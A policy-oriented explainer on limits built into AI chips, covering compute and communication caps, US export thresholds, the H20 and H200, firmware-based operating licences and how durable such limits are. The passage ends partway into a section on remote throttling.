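# Limits Built into AI Chips: Compute Caps, Communication Limits and Whether They Can Last

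## How AI chips work together, and why people want to limit them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A limit built into such a chip restricts how fast it computes, how much it computes in total, or how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Manufacturers have sold chips with reduced speeds to comply with export rules, and researchers have proposed much stricter limits, such as making chips slow down unless they receive a fresh digital permission. The usual aim is to restrain or supervise the training of the largest AI models without affecting ordinary uses of AI. Whether a limit can do this depends on how the chips work and how developers combine them.

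### Arithmetic, memory and interconnect

A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. To process a piece of text, a chip converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, layer by layer. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip does it.

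An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format common in AI, according to *All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin, Sholto Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Laws about AI training tend to set thresholds by total operations rather than speed. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵, as the policy researchers Heim, Anderljung and Belfield note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024). At its rated speed, one H100 would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 100,000 of them would take about twelve days if they could share the work perfectly.

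They cannot, because chips have to wait for data. A chip's performance depends on its arithmetic speed, its memory, and its interconnect, which is the set of links over which it exchanges data with other chips. Both the size and the speed of the memory matter. An H100 typically holds 80 gigabytes, so a bigger model must be spread over several chips. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and the H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second.

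The time a chip needs for a job's arithmetic is the number of operations divided by the chip's FLOP/s, and the time it needs to move the data is the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. Chips can usually do both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long the job takes. On an H100, the two times are equal at about 300 operations per byte read from memory, and a job that does fewer leaves arithmetic units idle. When a language model processes a batch of text, the number of operations per byte roughly equals the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the batch. A chip that produces one token at a time for a single user therefore runs at well under one per cent of its rated speed. Training gets much closer to the rated speed because it processes thousands of tokens at once.

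The same reasoning applies between chips. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of two TPUs that split the multiplication of two matrices, or tables of numbers. Each TPU can do 197 trillion FLOP/s, and the link between them carries 45 gigabytes per second in each direction. Both chips stay fully busy only if the side of the matrices that is divided between them is more than about 8,755 numbers long. If the link were half as fast, that side would have to be twice as long. A cap on arithmetic, memory or interconnect therefore slows only work that depends heavily on that resource, so anyone designing a limit has to know which resource the unwanted work needs most.

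### Training and inference

Training sets a model's weights. Developers do it on clusters, sets of chips linked to work on one job, and the biggest clusters hold 100,000 chips or more. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes how Meta trains at that size. (Nvidia's AI chips are called GPUs, or graphics processing units, because they were first developed for computer graphics.) The system makes several copies of the model, called replicas, and spreads each one over thousands of chips. Each replica predicts its own share of the training text and calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the errors. Together, these corrections are called the gradient. Chips that hold the same part of the model in different replicas then exchange their gradients, add them up and make the same adjustments to their weights, so all replicas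 match when the next step begins. Each step takes about 20 seconds, and training repeats it for weeks or months.

Chips inside a replica pass intermediate results to one another throughout the step, so any delay stalls the arithmetic. Replicas exchange gradients only periodically, and that exchange tolerates delay better. Meta's cluster of 100,000 chips does not fit in one building, so its engineers keep each replica within a building and send gradients between buildings, where a message takes 30 times as long to arrive as it does within a rack.

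This much coupling makes a large cluster fragile. In ordinary synchronous training, one broken chip halts all the others. Salpekar and colleagues report that with 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes and a restart takes 10 minutes, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for useful work. They raised the figure to 80 per cent by letting healthy replicas carry on while the broken one recovers. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to make training depend less on constant, flawless links, even if they have no wish to get round a limit.

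Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer linked chips than training one. The weights no longer change, so copies of the model have no gradients to exchange, and a company can serve more users by starting more copies. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights and answer quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a setup recipe for model-serving software. At roughly half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. The recipes in Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* run one copy on 8 or 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or on 32 of its older H200 chips.

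Some operators link more chips than that for inference. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) reports that the operators of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, spread 256 experts over 320 chips during the stage that generates text, with spare copies of the busiest experts. Inference also benefits from fast links. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) presents communication software that Meta built for both training, which has to synchronise huge numbers of chips, and inference, which has to answer with little delay. Still, 320 chips is far fewer than 100,000, so a limit that stopped chips from joining very large groups would in principle hit training hardest.

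### How fast the links are

Link speeds fall steeply with distance. Nvidia adds both directions together when it quotes the speed of its in-server links, but network speeds usually refer to one direction. The table therefore halves Nvidia's in-server figures to give one-way speeds for each chip, in gigabytes per second. The figures come from Nvidia's specifications and, for the network links, also from *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) for the H100 and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* for Blackwell Ultra.

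| Nvidia generation | Inside the server or rack | Between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 450 | 50 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 900 | 100 |
| Rubin | 1,800 | 200 |

Both kinds of link have doubled in speed with each generation, so the inner links are still nine times as fast as the outer ones. The number of chips joined by the inner links has grown more. In the H100 generation, they joined 8 chips in a server. In Blackwell and Rubin systems, they can join 72 chips across a whole rack, and Nvidia describes the Rubin rack as a single tightly coupled accelerator. A group of chips joined by very fast links is called a pod.

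Home internet is far slower than the links between AI chips. The measurement firm Ookla put the world average for fixed connections in October 2026 at about 140 megabits per second for downloads and 71 for uploads, according to a Greek news report, madata.gr's *Η Ελλάδα στην 80ή θέση στον κόσμο στο σταθερό ίντερνετ*. At eight bits to the byte, the upload speed is about 9 megabytes per second, and a Rubin chip's network link is some 22,000 times faster. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes for each number in the gradient, one full gradient is two terabytes. Sending it over the average home connection would take more than two and a half days, while Meta's cluster completes a whole training step in 20 seconds. Training over slow links is feasible only with methods that send much less data, or send it much less often.

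### Where a restriction can sit

A manufacturer or government can restrict a chip at several levels, and who can undo the restriction depends largely on the level. The deepest level is the circuit layout. If the designer leaves out a link or includes fewer arithmetic units, nobody can add them later without making a different chip.

Fuses are microscopic elements that the factory can permanently alter after making the chip. Manufacturers use them to switch off defective parts and to sell one design in several grades, with some units disabled in the cheaper versions. The disabled circuits remain on the chip, but the owner has no ordinary way to reconnect them.

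Firmware is low-level code, stored on a device, that starts and manages its hardware. It can set how fast the chip runs or which links it opens. The manufacturer can replace firmware after the sale, and so loosen or tighten any limit it contains. Manufacturers usually protect firmware with a digital signature. With secure boot, the device checks at start-up that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and does not run anything else. Nvidia lists secure boot and firmware authentication among the features of ConnectX-9, the network card in its Rubin systems. A limit in firmware depends on that check, which fails if the manufacturer's secret signing key leaks.

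The driver is a program on the host computer that passes instructions from other software to the chip. The computer's owner can, with enough skill, modify the driver, go back to an older version or write a substitute.

Contract terms rely on the threat of legal action because they don't change the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service. However, a company can amend a contract quickly, whereas a badly chosen limit in the circuits lasts as long as the chip does.

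### Why regulators look at compute

Policy researchers use the word compute for computing power as an input to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why compute attracts regulators. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure their FLOP/s and bandwidth. Finally, very few firms make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. Rules about these chips need not disturb the rest of the electronics industry, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to an estimate that O'Gara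 and colleagues cite.

The other ingredients of AI are data, algorithms and, once training is over, the finished weights. All of them are information, so copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Moonshot distributes the weights of Kimi K3 through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the 1.4 terabytes would download in under a day at the average home connection speed. That connection is far too slow for ordinary large-scale training but fast enough to copy the finished weights, and nobody can recall them once they are out.

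Limiting compute is a less precise way to control AI than this contrast suggests. Heim and colleagues concede that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the amount and cost of compute needed for any given ability, which makes that ability harder to detect and to withhold. They answer that the most capable models will still come from a small number of developers as long as extra compute keeps improving results. That answer supports rules about the frontier, but it does little about abilities that were at the frontier three years ago and have since become cheap, or about specialised models that never needed much compute. They give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, a thousandth of the American reporting threshold. A limit strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch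 many harmless ones.

Most existing restrictions on AI chips apply at the point of sale, through export rules on who may buy which chip. They are much less effective once a chip has changed hands, and O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence that smugglers and middlemen have diverted AI chips on a large scale to countries under US controls. A restriction built into the chip would still apply after the chip changed hands. So would a restriction in the driver, at least until the new owner replaced the driver. The owner has physical access to the chip for years and may have excellent engineers and government funding. The question is whether a limit in the chip could withstand such an owner when a rule in software would not.

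## What counts as a hardware limit

A hardware limit is a restriction on what a chip can do that the chip or its enclosure enforces and that the owner cannot lift by changing ordinary software. Ordinary software means anything the owner is free to replace, such as the operating system, the driver or the training program. The enclosure is a housing fixed around the chip that moves with it. A restriction counts whether the manufacturer added it to satisfy a regulator, to charge more for a faster version or for any other reason. It also counts even if an owner with a laboratory or a stolen signing key may be able to get past it.

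### How the limits differ

A cap on speed makes every job slower, but the owner can compensate with more chips or more time. At half speed, a job needs at least twice as many chips to finish by the same date. A cap on total computation stops a chip after a set number of operations, so the owner can no longer compensate by waiting, but can still buy more chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes such caps for international use, acknowledges that developers could evade them by splitting up a task, and suggests limiting cluster size as one remedy. A cap on connection limits how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, or how many chips it can exchange data with. This makes buying more chips a less effective way around the other caps, because extra chips add little to ordinary training if they cannot exchange gradients in time.

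Proposals for international AI agreements include limits on chip communication more often than limits on computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals. Five restrict bandwidth or delay, four include switches that disable the chip, and only two restrict arithmetic speed or precision. Seven of the eight also call for on-site inspectors, so few rely on hardware limits alone.

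Limits also differ in who can change them. The manufacturer sets a static cap permanently when it designs or makes the chip. An authorised party can raise or lower an adjustable limit after the sale. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a static cap is no use to someone who wants to run frontier models at full speed and slow them down only in an emergency. They simulated circuits that would slow a chip by degrees, on command.

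The authorised party need not be a government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a guarantee processor, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks rules before work goes ahead. Under what the paper calls a binding commitment, the owner voluntarily accepts a rule, cannot remove it for a set period, and can prove to others that it is in force. This might suit two rival companies that each want proof of the other's restraint. Under discretionary enforcement, the chip needs an authority's approval before it does some or all of its work, which gives an outsider power over the chip even if its owner objects.

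Finally, limits differ in what an owner would have to alter to remove them, which ranges from the firmware to the circuits themselves. Rohlf (2024), who writes on computer security, notes that a pure hardware mechanism is harder to defeat but costs more per chip and is harder to update. Security circuits on the chip also take up space that could hold arithmetic units.

### Limiting, monitoring and verifying

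A chip that reports its location or workload lets others find out if its owner takes it to a forbidden country or uses it to train a forbidden model, but the reporting does not by itself prevent either. Monitoring means gathering information about where chips are and what they are doing, while verification means confirming a particular claim, such as that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

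*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separates verification from operating licences, which are signed digital permissions that a chip needs to work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) also lists verification of a chip's location or workload separately from enforcement of restrictions on its use.

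The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced by Senator Tom Cotton, would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, possibly including periodic location checks, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A location check alone could expose a smuggled chip but would leave it running. The check would be part of a hardware limit if the chip shut down whenever it failed.

Many components can be used either to monitor a chip or to limit it. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and data transfers. These counters don't restrict anything, but they would become part of a limit if the chip stopped when the count reached a set maximum. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted links that could help an inspector confirm which chips are working together and could also cap the number of chips in a group. A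 buyer who accepts a monitoring circuit therefore has reason to ask whether a later firmware update could turn it into a limit.

### Hard cases

Manufacturers sometimes sell a slower version of a chip in one market, as Nvidia has done to comply with export rules. The reduction counts as a hardware limit if it is built into the circuits, fuses or firmware that the owner cannot replace, but not if only the driver enforces it.

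A limit of this kind can work as designed and still fail to restrict the use that matters. Nvidia artificially slowed double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64-bit numbers, on its GeForce gaming chips, according to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*. This did not affect games, but it made many scientific programs far slower, which gave scientific customers a reason to buy Nvidia's expensive data-centre chips. Newer kinds of work depended less on double precision, and customers began to fill data centres with gaming chips.

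Nvidia responded with a contract term. Around the start of 2018, it added a clause to its GeForce software licence that barred use in data centres, except for blockchain processing (The Register, 2018). A later driver licence keeps the ban but drops the exception (NVIDIA, 2025). The clause is not a hardware limit, because a gaming chip runs just as fast in a data centre as in a home computer. The earlier licence did not cover the sale of the chip. A company that broke its terms lost the right to use the software and had to destroy its copies, but this had no effect unless Nvidia found out and acted.

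Intel On Demand, by contrast, was a hardware limit with a commercial purpose. Intel built special-purpose circuits into its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, which are general-purpose server chips, and locked some of them until the buyer paid. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* lists circuits for compression, encryption and faster data movement among the locked features. Customers could pay once to unlock a feature permanently or pay according to use (Tom's Hardware, *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*). They unlocked it by loading a certificate and a licence file for one particular processor, and the other processors in the same machine stayed locked (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs*).

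The circuits were present from the start, but the owner needed a licence from Intel to use them. That makes On Demand an adjustable limit, although it restricted only particular functions. A Xeon without a licence still worked as an ordinary processor at its usual speed. An operating licence for AI chips would be much more restrictive, because a chip without one would slow drastically or stop.

On Demand did not last. Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and Killian reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the scheme. Customers had already objected in 2010, when Intel charged $50 to unlock features of a Pentium chip, as HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) recalls. Killian hopes that somebody will break the locks on the older chips before Intel stops supporting them. Otherwise, owners would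 have no way to unlock the features once support ends. Any adjustable limit carries this risk, since the chip can outlast the organisation that can lift the limit.

A limit enforced only by firmware is harder to classify, because whether the owner can remove it depends on the rest of the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an operating licence that a manufacturer could add to existing AI chips through a firmware update. To prevent the owner from removing it, the chip must have secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up. The chip must also reject genuine firmware that predates the limit, which it can do by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. It also needs memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, or some other way to stop the owner from reusing a licence.

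Nvidia's documentation for the H100 mentions signed firmware and protection against reverting to older versions, and Petrie infers that the chip also has the necessary memory, though perhaps little to spare. A firmware limit counts as a hardware limit on a chip with these features, because without them the owner could replace the firmware. Even on an H100, a new limit takes effect only when the owner installs the update, so Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it or make installation a condition of easier approval for future purchases. The limit also depends on keeping both the manufacturer's and the regulator's signing keys secure, since a thief with the regulator's key could issue licences.

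A cap on a building's electricity supply is not a hardware limit, even though it is physical and software cannot remove it, because neither the chip nor its enclosure enforces it. The chips regain their full speed once someone moves them to another building. The cap can still restrict computing. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one H100 chip. At their rated speed, that many chips would need nearly four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. More efficient chips would need less time on the same supply, so a fixed power cap becomes looser with each generation. Koopmanschap and Barten value central control of electricity mainly as a last resort, because the operator can cut the power to every chip in a monitored facility from one point if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

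### How ready the mechanisms are

Few of the proposed mechanisms exist in a form that a regulator could use. Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed the policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026 and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale:

- **Currently deployable:** functional prototypes or production systems exist.
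- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative:** nobody has a clear way to build it.

Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Several mechanisms have two ratings because one version is much more developed than another. Ansari rated the enforcement mechanisms as follows.

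| Enforcement mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refuse or restrict service | Currently deployable |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable; near-term for comprehensive production controls |
| Licensing of large training runs | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D if hardware enforces it |
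| Limits on networking between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on the chip |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D; speculative politically |

Enforcement is a broader category than limiting. Every entry with a deployable version relies on laws and companies obeying them, and the versions that would be hardware limits either require R&D or are speculative. However, the list has no separate entry for chips whose speed is permanently reduced, which manufacturers already sell. The low ratings therefore apply to adjustable limits and limits on connection, and are weak evidence about static speed caps.

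Ansari then considered which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own inspectors, and industry self-regulation. The main result is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. They include on-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches, all of which require R&D. A domestic regulator can manage without them because it can order cloud companies to hand over their records. International inspectors have no such authority over companies in a rival state, so they have a greater need for evidence and restraints that don't depend on the companies' cooperation.

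But Ansari also rates physical inspection and electricity monitoring as well suited to a treaty, and both can be deployed now, though power readings alone can only detect large facilities and cannot show that they are training AI. States could start inspecting one another's data centres before they have chips that stop by themselves when someone breaks the rules.

Ansari estimates that such chips would take six to eight years or more to develop and come into wide use. This combines CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development with a further four years for the chips to spread. On Ansari's pessimistic assumptions, the concentration of chipmaking that would let governments impose these mechanisms could erode by about 2032, before the mechanisms are in wide use.

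The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, made without consulting a panel of experts, and secret or proprietary projects may be further along. Ansari also repeats a comparison of operating licences to Intel On Demand that treats On Demand as a commercially viable product, although Intel had archived the code five months earlier. On Demand is good evidence that a manufacturer can build licence checks into a chip, but not that customers will accept them.

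How ready an operating licence is also depends on whom it has to stop. Petrie estimated that a firmware version would take about three months to demonstrate and six to make more robust, which is close to Ansari's definition of near-term, but it would remain open to physical attack. Ansari's standard, which does not require an unbreakable chip, is that breaking the limit should cost a company more than obeying it, and that a state that tampers with its chips should leave traces inspectors can find. A firmware licence might meet the first requirement fairly soon, but the second requires tamper-evident hardware, which CNAS treats as a later stage of development.

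## Limits on how fast a chip computes

Manufacturers permanently slow some chips, mainly because of US export rules, and this is the only hardware limit on AI in wide use. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, has required licences to export AI chips above set speed thresholds to China and several other countries. Nvidia designed slower chips that fall just below these thresholds, although the rules do not require manufacturers to slow their chips.

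### The American thresholds

The US export control list covers AI chips under entry 3A090, which uses two measurements. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the die, which is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.

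TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so one threshold can cover every number format. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is almost the same for both. If the threshold applied to only one format, a designer could slow that format and leave the others alone, so the highest TPP for any format counts. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for calculations that can skip zeros, but BIS does not count it.

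Limits on performance density address a different evasion, in which a company could sell many small chips, each with a modest TPP, for the buyer to combine. Small dies packed with modern arithmetic units have a high density, so they can need a licence even when their TPP is low. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table, which follows the February 2025 text.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
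|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

BIS introduced these two paragraphs in October 2023, according to the Federal Register (2023). They replaced an earlier version that also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips.

The table leaves little room for a data-centre chip that needs no licence. Below a TPP of 1,600, a chip needs no licence whatever its density. Between 1,600 and 2,400, its density must stay under 3.2, which requires a die of at least 500 square millimetres, rising to 750 as TPP approaches 2,400. Above 2,400, the density must stay under 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres. The H100's die measures about 814, close to the largest that chip factories can print in one piece. The practical ceiling for a single-die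 chip is therefore a TPP just under 2,400.

The rule is looser for gaming chips. If the manufacturer neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, 3A090 applies only if the chip's TPP is at least 4,800, whatever its density. Two chips with similar circuits can therefore be treated differently because of how their maker sells them, even though customers have filled data centres with gaming chips before.

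### The H20

Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Nvidia designed the H20 specifically to meet the American limits for China. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, about 15 per cent of the H100's speed. Its TPP is 2,368, just 32 below the threshold. Its die is as large as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, which is also within the limit.

The large die helps Nvidia to comply. BIS calculates density using the whole area of the die, so circuits that the manufacturer has switched off still lower it. An equally fast chip on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have needed a licence. The thresholds therefore give companies a reason to take a big, fast design and disable much of it.

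Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but not its memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35. BIS controls exports of high-bandwidth memory as a separate component, but not memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing, so the control did not apply to the H20's memory.

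Staying under the thresholds did not guarantee Nvidia the right to sell. Becher reports that the US government halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. The chip had not changed in the meantime. A manufacturer that spends years designing a chip to fit a threshold risks the government moving the threshold or adding a requirement before sales have covered the chip's cost.

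### The rules in December 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to send much faster chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The table uses the manufacturers' specifications.

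| Chip | Trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a BIS statement that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. One condition is that the combined TPP of a product's exports to China may not exceed half the combined TPP the company has shipped to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers, and military uses remain forbidden.

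An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment before it leaves the country. It checks the TPP, the memory and the speed of the links against the application. A practical strength of static caps is that if the owner cannot raise the chip's speed, the laboratory only has to measure it once, before export, to show that the chip complies.

The new TPP threshold is almost nine times the one the H20 was designed to avoid, and it may rise again. President Trump said in November 2026 that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once Nvidia has a newer product, according to *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026), an Indonesian news report. A threshold that rises with each generation would keep Chinese buyers behind American ones but would not hold them below any fixed level of computing power.

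For now, the United States lets Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips to vetted Chinese firms but bars sales of its Blackwell and Rubin chips to China (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he expected no change in the policy (International Business Times, *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*).

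US approval has not led to steady sales. China approved the first deliveries of H200s to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, and most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October and then stopped shipping them. The company gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. China wants to depend less on American chips, so its import policy also restricts the supply of H200s.

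### What a speed cap cannot do

The amount of computation in a training run is the product of four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips actually achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or recovering from faults. A speed cap limits only the rated speed, so the developer can still raise utilisation and the other factors that determine total compute.

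A developer who wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation needs about 29,000 H100s, because each contributes 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations. The same job takes about 195,000 H20s. A developer with only 29,000 H20s could still finish in about 670 days.

The extra chips are a burden. At their maximum rated power, the 29,000 H100s draw about 20 megawatts and the 195,000 H20s about 78, before counting cooling and other equipment. A bigger site is easier to spot in satellite images and easier for electricity companies to notice. The H20s would also cost more in total than the H100s unless Nvidia sold each one for less than about 15 per cent of the price of an H100.

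Faults also become a bigger problem. At the failure rate Meta's engineers reported, a cluster of 195,000 chips would have a fault about every nine minutes. If every chip had to stop for a ten-minute restart each time, the run would make no progress. The run would need Meta's method of letting healthy parts of the cluster continue, and even then the assumed 40 per cent utilisation may be optimistic.

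However, a slower chip spends less of its time waiting for data. Nvidia kept the H20's memory and in-server links fast, so it has more bandwidth per arithmetic unit than an H100. If that raised utilisation from 40 to 60 per cent, the developer would need about 130,000 H20s instead of 195,000. The penalty for using capped chips could therefore be well below the factor of 6.7 that the rated speeds imply.

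The cap makes a large training run more expensive and harder to hide, but a rich and patient developer can still complete one. Whether this is enough depends on the policy's aim. The cap might delay a rival by a year or force it to choose between projects, and it would also slow the experiments developers run before a large training run. It could not enforce a treaty that banned all runs above 10²⁶ operations.

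A large number of slow chips can easily make up for their lack of speed. Myre (2026) reports in *Business opportunity or security threat?* that by May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. Even if all of them were as slow as the H20, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. No single developer has such a cluster, because the approvals covered many buyers and many of the chips never reached them. Republic World reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, enough for one company to perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months.

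BIS has begun to count the combined performance of many chips as well as the performance of each one. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. The same rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement for the fastest chips with narrower controls, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but still uses 3A090 to identify the chips they cover.

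The threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also corresponds to about 5,070 H20s, so a buyer gains nothing by choosing slower chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, chips totalling 12 million TPP would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore comes much closer to capping large training runs than any limit on a single chip does. However, it is a rule about customers, and nothing in the chips enforces it, so they would still run at full speed in a data centre that lied about its customers.

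### Why slow arithmetic can still serve users well

Caps on arithmetic speed also do little to restrict inference when a chip serves few users, because the chip then spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory.

A model with 35 billion parameters at two bytes each has 70 gigabytes of weights. Reading them once takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic for one token takes the H100 about 0.07 milliseconds and the H20 about 0.47. With a single user, memory speed therefore limits both chips, and the H20 generates tokens about a fifth faster than the H100 despite the compute cap.

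Serving more users at once changes the comparison, because a chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each user. In this example, the H20 keeps its lead up to about 44 users. Beyond that, its arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck, and at about 300 users the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. The example leaves out the memory that each user's conversation occupies. Including it would help the H20, which has 26 gigabytes left after loading the weights, while the H100 has only 10.

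A cap on arithmetic therefore restricts training and large-scale inference far more than inference for a few users at a time. That suits a regulator who worries only about who can train frontier models, but restricting the use of a finished model requires limiting memory bandwidth as well. The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth. The January 2026 policy does, though its limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second is nearly twice the H100's bandwidth.

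### Slowing a chip while it runs

Ma and Forzani of Princeton University designed their controls so that an authorised party could gradually slow a chip at any time. They think shutting the chip off entirely is too drastic when nobody is sure whether the danger is real, because it would also stop every harmless program on the chip.

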